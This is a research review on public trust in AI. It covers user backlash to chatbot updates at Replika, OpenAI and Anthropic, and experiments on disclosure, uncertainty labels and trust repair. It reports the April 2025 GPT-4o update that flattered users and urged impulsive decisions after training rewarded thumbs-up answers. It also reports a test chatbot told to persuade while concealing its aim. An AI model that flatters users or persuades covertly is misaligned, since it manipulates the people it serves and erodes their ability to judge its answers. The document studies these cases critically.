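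The police lost about twice as much trust as hospitals, although people trusted the two almost equally at the start. This fits the idea that people worry about power, since police can use AI to identify and arrest someone, while a hospital normally uses it to treat patients. But the question didn't specify what the AI did, so respondents had to imagine it.

Government agencies gained a little trust, which puzzled Collins and Jones. They suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. That would be a mild form of substitution, with AI making a distrusted institution look better. The phrase "government agencies that use AI" may also have made people think of NASA rather than a tax office. The gain could easily be chance, since it was small and was only one of twelve such comparisons in the study.

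Training staff to recognise their unconscious biases also reduced trust, in companies by slightly more than AI did and in the police by about 0.5 points. Some people may have taken the mention of training as a sign that the institution had a problem with bias. Mentioning AI could similarly suggest that a company wants to replace its staff or monitor its customers. Collins and Jones collected the survey answers between July 2020 and April 2021, before most Americans had used a chatbot, so the effects on trust may be different now.

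In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) gave 349 employees a scenario in which an AI system recommended whom to hire. When the recommendation contradicted the company's stated hiring policy, participants were more likely to feel that the company had broken an unwritten agreement with its employees. That feeling reduced their trust in the AI's integrity and their willingness to follow its recommendation.

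This experiment comes closer than most surveys to testing spillover from an organisation to its AI, because participants felt that an agreement had been broken before they lost trust in the system. But Ghasemaghaei varied whether the AI's recommendation matched the company's policy, not the company's reputation. Participants could also have seen the recommendation as simply a malfunction. A stronger test would vary only what participants knew about the company.

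When the AI seemed less opaque, participants were more likely to act on their trust in its integrity, but they also reacted more strongly to a broken agreement. People may find it harder to excuse a decision as a glitch if they think they can see how the system reached it.

Some participants read that the company put performance first, and others read that it valued diversity and inclusion. Ghasemaghaei also found a stronger backlash when the AI contradicted the policy on diversity and inclusion.

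## What happened when companies changed AI products

The employees in Ghasemaghaei's experiment only imagined a company breaking an unwritten agreement. Users of Replika, ChatGPT and Claude have accused real companies of something similar after updates changed chatbots they depended on. Their complaints and the companies' replies suggest what people object to when a humanlike product changes and whom they hold responsible.

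### Replika becomes someone else

Luka marketed its chatbot Replika as a caring companion, and subscribers could also use it for erotic roleplay. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without telling them. When users flirted, Replika now replied "let's change the subject" instead of flirting back. Users didn't know why Replika had changed or how long the change would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

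In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Before the app update, users wrote 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and those mentioning mental health problems from 4 to 63. The share of negative posts didn't rise over the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year can't explain the difference.

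Many users wrote as though they had lost someone. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion, even though the app was still running. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. To test the idea, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion as it was or made it cold and uninterested in them. Some also read that they could go back to the original. Participants then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn the original.

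| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by only about a quarter. When nothing had changed, the same offer made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they wondered what the company had altered.

Another experiment suggests that an upgrade can also feel like a loss, even when it doesn't make the product worse at anything. Some participants imagined that their AI companion could now talk with more than 8,000 people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that it had become more capable, but their average mourning score was 40, compared with 14 among people whose companion stayed the same. The average was 21 among those who imagined that their companion simply understood language better. These were reactions to imagined updates,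 and mourning a companion isn't the same as distrusting it.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained its flattery made it unusable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

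OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when training the model. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

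OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The trial may have missed the problem because flattery is pleasant at first. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that an engaging manner lost much of its advantage over a month of use.

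OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain their known limitations. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was making the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2, more conversational.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

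On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It promoted GPT-5's coding ability and lower rate of false statements, but many users complained about losing GPT-4o. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration, which probably made the reaction worse. A few months earlier, users had complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable. These were not necessarily the same people, and the version removed in August was the more balanced one that followed the April update.

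Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours. It soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a new version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o, but only for people who wanted that.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Some posts did both. One user ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model.

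Users also called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the newer models were less empathetic. Users may have noticed some other difference in manner and described it as coldness.

New models don't always provoke this reaction. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to classify posts as positive, neutral or negative, and compared the share of each before and after each release.

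| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 points | +0.1 points |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 points | +8.0 points |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points |

DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception, largely because so many people wanted to try it that the service kept failing. With GPT-5, people objected that OpenAI had removed features and forced them to upgrade, and that their writing and coding routines no longer worked. Claude 4, by contrast, coincided with the general release of Claude Code, a tool that many programmers liked. Users seem to accept a new model readily when it gives them something they want without removing something they rely on.

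Opinion partly recovered after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer complaints rather than great enthusiasm for the new model. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1's personality and customisation options.

### GPT-4o's final retirement

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. The company thought newer models now met those needs, and said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

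ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of them is half a million people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, who had to select it themselves. If the 0.1% refers to all users, the share was higher among people who could choose the model.

This time OpenAI gave two weeks' notice and did not reverse its decision. The protest was larger than in August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and daily posts peaked around the retirement. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who urged others to start filling out petitions again.

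On 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the version of GPT-4o that it had offered developers as equivalent to the one in ChatGPT, though developers could still use an older, fixed version in their own software. In March it retired GPT-5.1, so people who had reluctantly switched to that model had to switch again.

### Claude's bugs

Anthropic's users complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers were getting worse, although the company had not decided to change them. Anthropic first reported two bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices. One had affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 since 5 August and worsened at the end of the month. Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs, and said it never intentionally lowered quality because of demand.

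On 17 September Anthropic published a technical account of three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and selected lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the bugs.

A similar dispute in spring 2026 is more instructive because Anthropic had made the changes on purpose. Programmers complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Fortune reported on the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the problem to three separate changes and repeated that the company never intentionally degrades its models.

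One change had lowered how much Claude Code reasoned by default. Another, on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour, to speed them up. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third changed the model's instructions, and Anthropic linked it to a 3% drop in an evaluation. Anthropic reversed or fixed the three changes on 7, 10 and 20 April, and reset usage limits for all subscribers as compensation.

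InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although inconsistent complaints can look like imagination or bad luck. A company that dismisses such complaints may therefore miss a real fault, and users who later learn that their complaints were right may trust its next denial less.

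### Did users blame the chatbot or its maker?

Users mostly blamed the companies. In the Replika posts, "company" and "refund" were among the words that appeared most often alongside negative emotions. Lai found that GPT-4o's admirers directed their accusations at OpenAI and Altman personally. One also defended the new model: "please don't hate the 5. It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy."

The people who saw GPT-4o as most human were often the angriest with OpenAI. Someone might expect the opposite from Vanneste and Puranam's prediction that people blame the designer less and the AI more as the AI seems more like an agent. But their prediction concerns an AI that does something wrong. GPT-4o's admirers thought OpenAI had wronged the AI, and they were using a hashtag that called for saving it, so they were unlikely to blame GPT-4o.

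Some users did blame a chatbot. "Rejection" was also among the words most associated with negative emotions in the Replika posts, and one person in Lai's study accused GPT-5 of deflecting blame and ignoring users' feelings. In the flattery case, where the system itself behaved badly, a user on OpenAI's forum still blamed the company. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, this user called the flattery manipulation and complained that there was no accountability. One post can't establish what most users thought, but it shows that someone can find a chatbot disturbingly humanlike and still hold the company responsible.

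These cases suggest another way that humanlike design can lead to distrust. The fonder people are of a chatbot, the more its company's decisions can hurt them and make them feel betrayed by the company. A friendly personality may therefore make ordinary product decisions riskier for the company, even if nobody expects the chatbot itself to betray them.

### The change, the notice or the choice?

OpenAI gave users almost no warning in August 2025 and two weeks' notice in February 2026, but the February protest was larger. Notice was therefore not enough to prevent a protest, though it may still have helped people save their work or say goodbye. The comparison does not show that notice was useless, because the February decision was final, and the protesters had become organised and knew that OpenAI had given in once before.

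In Wu's study, protesters made specific demands in 27,560 posts, and a post could include several. They asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of these posts, and asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%. In about 20%, they asked for more control over which model they used. They asked for a fairer transition, with longer notice or a better replacement, in only 12%, and for compensation or some other remedy in 1%. These percentages are rough because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and has not yet tested how reliably it classified the demands.

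Losing a choice seems to have led people to argue more in terms of rights. Lai found language about rights in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% contained language about rights. Posts about losing a choice did not contain significantly more language of grief or friendship. The link with rights is partly unsurprising, since someone who says a company forced a change on them is already close to claiming a right. Only 72 of the 1,482 posts explicitly mentioned losing a choice, though Lai's word search probably missed others.

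Users had different reasons for wanting the option to use GPT-4o. Among the comments in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a Japanese user missed the old model's warmth, while an English-speaking user thought the new one reasoned badly. OpenAI met both needs by restoring GPT-4o, without having to decide which complaint was justified.

The change itself probably mattered most to people who had treated a chatbot as a companion. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who could go back to the earlier version still expected far more mourning than people whose companion had never changed. Programmers who used Claude Code presumably wanted a tool that worked and had less reason to care whether it was the same individual.

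Anthropic has tried to prepare for such losses. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it acknowledged that people who value a model's particular character lose something when it is retired, even if the replacement is more capable. It promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and published guidance for users who have to switch.

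Anthropic did not promise to keep old models available, though it was exploring this for some of them. Storing a model's weights means the company could bring it back later, but does not by itself let users talk to it now. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

### Did an explanation end the suspicion?

In his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation of the flattery update "relatively thin" but was delighted by the fuller second one. He also welcomed the detail in Anthropic's account of its 2025 bugs, although he thought the episode had damaged the company's reputation for reliability (Willison, 2025). Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, also appreciated the details but considered them the minimum the company owed its users.

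In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained what had caused the reported problems, but it also revealed a decision that one user on the forum Hacker News disliked. The user found the lower default level of reasoning fairly forgivable but could not understand why Anthropic had wanted to clear Claude's earlier reasoning from idle sessions. They often left a session for days and expected to resume it with everything intact.

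Anthropic's denial was also less reassuring the second time. In 2025 the company could blame bugs alone, but in 2026 it had chosen to make Claude Code reason less by default, even if it never meant to make the product worse. Less reasoning generally uses less computing power, and The Decoder connected the episode with an industry-wide shortage of it. Someone who already suspected Anthropic of cutting costs could therefore accept its whole explanation and still be suspicious.

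Employees' remarks elsewhere can also undermine an official explanation. In November 2025, according to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. About three months later, OpenAI told users that it had not taken the decision to retire GPT-4o lightly. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts with specific demands objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional.

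None of this evidence measures how suspicious the same people were before and after an explanation. Reddit posts about Anthropic became steadily more favourable between late 2023 and late 2025, with negative posts falling from 49% to 27%. The 2025 bugs evidently did not undo this trend, though negative posts rose by 6.4 points with the release of Claude 4.1, and Anthropic was still monitoring complaints about that model in September. Anthropic's explanation may have helped opinion recover, but so may the end of the bugs and the popularity of Claude Code.

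### Complaints and lost users

People who post about a chatbot are not typical of its users. Wu's study covered 6,270 accounts, about one for every 80,000 people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, and each account posted almost ten times on average. The 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts. People who write for an audience may also exaggerate their grief or anger, and AI may have written some of the posts.

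There is also no comparison group of similar users who kept the old product while others lost it. De Freitas and colleagues came closest by comparing the Replika posts with posts from the previous year and with reactions to another update. Companies can probably make the best comparisons, because they can give two versions of a chatbot to random groups of users. But OpenAI ran such a test before the flattering update, and the result was misleading because the test measured whether people liked the new version rather than whether they should trust it.

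Even an accurate count of complaints would not show how many people lost trust or stopped using a product. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early February 2026 that rivals such as Google's Gemini were catching up with ChatGPT. Some people who left ChatGPT may have been upset about GPT-4o, but others may have found a product they preferred.

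The users who protested most loudly may have been among the least likely to leave. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that users who thought their companion could exist only on GPT-4o had no reason to look for it at another company, so they put pressure on OpenAI instead. This resembles Luhmann's expectation that people who lose confidence in a system they can't leave will stay and feel alienated from it. People with weaker ties to a chatbot can cancel their subscription without telling anyone. If critics do this, complaints will fall even though the company has not regained their trust.

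## Experiments on disclosure, explanation and apology

Experiments can test which messages preserve more trust by giving different ones to randomly assigned groups. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases don't allow this comparison because each company told users about its changes in only one way. Researchers have mostly tested messages that admit AI did some of the work and messages that tell people how reliable an AI's answer is.

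### Admitting the use of AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less for grading with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less for using it. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss of trust. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

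Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for the setting. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they tested this in 2026 with 94 people who imagined working in a warehouse. The participants read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol.

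Those who knew about ChatGPT trusted the director less (2.38 compared with 2.81, d = 0.46). They also found the director's way of working less typical, and the director less committed to the job and less authentic. The researchers think people make these judgments in that order, first noticing an unusual practice and then questioning effort and sincerity. A second experiment found the same pattern. But the researchers randomised only the disclosure, so people who had already lost trust in the director may have rated everything else low. The task was also a dismissal, which most people would want a human to take trouble over.

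If this explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes a normal part of office work. It also applies more to a company's own conduct than to its product. Customers might think less of a company for having a chatbot write its apology, but they already know its chatbot is a machine.

Trust fell more when someone else exposed the use of AI, for example through an AI detector, than when the user disclosed it. The researchers conclude that honesty may be the better policy. Whether it also preserves more trust depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure lowers it by 40%. Hiding the use of AI loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. The calculation leaves out the client's right to know, but it explains why people keep quiet. An AI company is less able to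 hide its conduct, because millions of people use its products every day and some of them will notice a change.

### Later tests of the disclosure penalty

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT praised remote work. The researchers then told participants who had written it and asked them to rate how trustworthy JT seemed on a seven-point scale.

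| Who wrote the text | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT, with an AI tool's help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| An AI tool alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

Participants trusted JT much less in both settings when AI had written the entire text. When AI had only helped, they trusted JT less for the post, but the small difference for the email could easily be chance. The email result fits the legitimacy explanation if people regard polishing an email with AI as ordinary. It fits less well with the earlier finding that even AI proofreading lowers trust. One difference is that the researchers, not JT, revealed the AI use, so participants could not give JT credit for being honest.

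Participants rated disclosing AI help as important (5.40 out of 7). They predicted that a disclosure would barely affect their view of a text and, if anything, would improve it slightly. Reactions to the social media post suggest otherwise. A company that asks customers how they would react to a disclosure may therefore get a misleading answer.

The penalty also appears in research on creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it. These ratings measure perceived quality rather than trust, and the two can differ. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much after learning about AI use, but thought its creator less qualified.

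Disclosure can also increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a test in which readers of research paper summaries speculated about where the text had come from when there was no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy, although readers still trusted summaries written entirely by AI the least. In advertising, too, disclosure has had both good and bad effects, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). A possible explanation for the mixed results is that disclosure reduces trust when people didn't suspect AI use, and can restore some when they did. None of these studies varied suspicion directly, and most of the evidence on disclosure comes from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

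The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested this with 34 people, who read news articles with no disclosure, then articles with either one line about AI use or a detailed account. The single line did not lower trust. The detailed account lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, and readers were willing to subscribe to the news outlet after 28% of the sessions with detailed disclosure, compared with 50% of those with none. Yet 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed version.

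Readers also checked an article's sources more often after either kind of disclosure, which a publisher should want if some of its articles contain errors. However, they mostly said they checked out of curiosity. The articles without a disclosure also always came first, so some readers may have checked more later because they had got used to the checking tool. The study had too few participants to guide the wording of disclosures, but its results justify a larger test.

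### Telling people that a chatbot is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. In the week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults. Each talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

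Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label. The label didn't make the chatbot seem colder or more manipulative. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they had been talking with an AI.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. Full disclosure made users more wary, but the researchers didn't test whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so the experiment can't show that it calibrated their trust. Users may have discounted accurate facts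 too.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with participants even when they were wrong slightly lowered moral trust (d = −0.18) and performance trust (d = −0.11), and made participants less keen to use it again.

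But people who saw the warning were about as sure that they had been right in the quarrel, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for. The experiment could not rule out a small effect on how right they felt, but a company that measured only trust would have concluded that the warning worked. People may find it easier to lower their opinion of a flatterer than to discount how the flattery makes them feel.

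Ordinary disclaimers may have even less effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants' trust in AI advice was generally high, averaging 3.9 on a five-point scale, whatever disclaimer came with it.

### Explanations and sources

Researchers have to measure reactions to right and wrong answers separately to find out whether a message calibrates trust or just raises or lowers it. Trust is better calibrated if the gap between the two reactions grows.

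Explanations tend not to help people calibrate their trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a language model more often when it explained its answer, whether the answer was correct or wrong. They also felt more confident and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. This casts doubt on the hope that showing users an AI's reasoning will let them judge it for themselves. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether people trust AI systems more when they can interpret them.

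Sources look more promising, because a reader can check them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also evidence that citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the answer. Links can thus reassure a reader who never opens them, much as a confident tone can.

### Stating how uncertain an answer is

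A chatbot could also tell people when it is unsure. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no scores.

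| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the ways of showing uncertainty clearly widened the gap, and the apparent narrowing with whole-answer scores could be due to chance. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often overall, even though it drew attention to the model's uncertainty. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without scores. Some participants may have felt that the system had already done the checking.

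None of the groups shown uncertainty scores answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw no scores. One reason is that language models are often overconfident, so the scores can show low uncertainty for wrong answers. Another is that half the model's answers were wrong, so agreeing with it more often did as much harm as good. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, highlighting words would raise their accuracy from about 81% to 86%. A message that only raises trust can therefore help users of a good system and harm users of a bad one, without making anyone better at telling which system is good.

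Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested simpler labels on 5,151 people. Each person saw one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a dose of blood-pressure medicine. Some answers came with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources. People rated high-confidence answers slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 compared with 3.62 on a five-point scale). They could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on their own, rating them 3.78 and 3.63.

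The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of label made no difference to trust, but correctness had a very large effect (d = 1.94). Among people who had seen a confidence message, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. This fits Slovic's asymmetry, although it may only mean that most people had expected a correct answer.

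This experiment also can't show whether an accurate label calibrates trust, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. But the labels moved opinion by only 0.15 points, which suggests that even perfectly accurate ones would have little effect. People may not know how to interpret such labels. In interviews with eight AI users, some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% chance of being right, others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, and one assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

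### A tool, an author and the people responsible

A company can describe the same system as a tool or as an agent with a name and personality. In the experiments on humanlike design, a name and a friendly manner made little difference to trust, and the banner reading "AI, not human" made none. Sahebi and colleagues' results suggest that the AI's role matters more. People accepted an AI that helped JT refine an email far more readily than one that wrote it without JT. The researchers called the AI a "tool" in both cases, so that label did not prevent the less favourable response when the AI wrote the email alone.

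A description of this kind can raise trust in the sender when it is true, but it could also backfire. If a company calls its assistant a tool and the assistant then cancels a booking on its own initiative, the customer may conclude that the company was hiding how much it had delegated to it.

Vanneste and Puranam's theory implies that naming the people responsible should draw attention back to them and reduce worry about betrayal by the system itself. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* comes nearest to testing this. Its detailed disclosures included an assurance that a human had approved the article and a contact for reporting errors. Interviewees saw the contact as a step towards accountability. The same disclosures lowered trust in lifestyle articles, but they also contained much more information about how the newsroom used AI, which could have outweighed the reassurance. A fairer test would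 vary only whether the message names somebody who will answer for mistakes.

### Repairing trust after an error

In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a thesis on teams of people and AI agents, Kox (2025) defines a trust violation as any behaviour by an AI that lowers someone's trust in it. Repair is what the agent does afterwards to regain that trust. Kox also considers steps an agent can take beforehand to reduce the loss of trust.

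A chatbot can also warn users that an answer may be wrong by labelling it as low-confidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.41 points after participants learned the truth if the chatbot had expressed low confidence, and by 0.57 if it had expressed high confidence. Part of the difference may be because participants trusted the confident answers slightly more to begin with. But the interviews support the idea that people resent misplaced confidence. One person said that a wrong answer with a low-confidence label was at least understandable. Another expected to be "very mad" about a confident mistake and would probably stop using AI.

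The best response to an error should depend on what people think caused it. An apology admits fault and implies that the same thing won't happen again. When a navigation program has misread a map, the admission does its maker little harm, because people already know about the mistake. When a booking assistant has favoured hotels in return for payment, an apology confirms that the company did it on purpose. A denial avoids that only while people believe it. Schilke and Reimann's participants reacted worst to people who had concealed their use of AI, without denying it, and were exposed by somebody else. They would presumably react even worse to a disproved denial.

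An explanation of the error might restore trust whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, since people find even a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with an explanation. A promise has the advantage that users can later check whether the company kept it.

It is also unclear whether an apology works better from a humanlike system. An apology such as "I'm so sorry, I should have caught that" may make a chatbot seem well-meaning. In Vanneste and Puranam's theory, it should also make the chatbot seem more like an agent, so a second mistake could feel more like a betrayal. None of the language-model experiments above included an apology after an error. A useful experiment would vary who apologises (a plain program, a humanlike chatbot or a manager at the company) and whether the fault has been fixed, and then expose participants to a second error.

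Kox's military example shows the danger of restoring too much trust. A soldier counting objects in hostile territory relies on a robot to warn of threats. If the robot misses a threat and then apologises so well that the soldier trusts it completely again, the soldier is in more danger than before, unless someone has fixed the sensor. The best message for repairing trust may therefore be one that leaves the soldier's trust lower for a while.

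### Certification labels and outside audits

People have to take a company's word for what it discloses about itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could misreport its chatbot's goals, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Two readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* worried that news outlets might use disclosures to look more honest than they were. Of the 34 readers, 24 wanted the government to regulate disclosure of AI use, although five of these doubted that anyone could enforce the rules.

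Most people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey expected an independent seal of approval to reassure them, but Sahebi and colleagues' participants predicted their own reactions badly. The experiments above did not test a seal, but they give some reason to doubt that one would reassure people who distrust the certifier. Two of the newspaper readers said they cared about who made a disclosure, not what it contained, and a seal contains even less information than a disclosure.

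Researchers could test this by showing people the same audit report but crediting it to a government agency, a university, a consumer group or a firm that the AI company pays. If trust rises only when people think well of the auditor, the label only transfers their existing trust in the auditor to the product. Half the participants should see a failed audit. The label calibrates trust if it raises trust in a product that passed and lowers it in one that failed. If people trust both products more because somebody inspected them, the label does little to help them judge which one deserves trust.

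### Messages that nobody here has tested

None of these experiments gave people advance notice of a change to an AI product, which is what users of Replika and GPT-4o most obviously lacked. An AI company could test the effect of notice cheaply. When it replaces a model, it could randomly assign users to receive no notice, two weeks' notice, or notice and the option of keeping the old model for a while. It could then compare how much each group trusted the company a month later and how many users had left.

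The experiments also provide little evidence about how these effects change over time. Most participants saw a message once, about a chatbot they had never used and would never use again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that even their disclosure of the chatbot's instructions would lose its effect as people got used to it, as many have with cookie notices. On the other hand, a company that gives accurate warnings for a year might earn more trust than any single message could. Someone who has depended on a chatbot for that long may also interpret an explanation differently from a paid participant who has never used it.

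### Could this research help companies win trust they don't deserve?

A company that knows which messages raise trust can use them to sell an unreliable product. It could add explanations and citations, for example, which people find convincing even when the answer is wrong. Everett and colleagues note that computer scientists design AI to be trusted partly so that more people will adopt it, and they question whether a world in which people trust AI is the right goal. The danger grows as researchers get better at winning trust, because a well-tested message could persuade millions of people to take bad medical advice.

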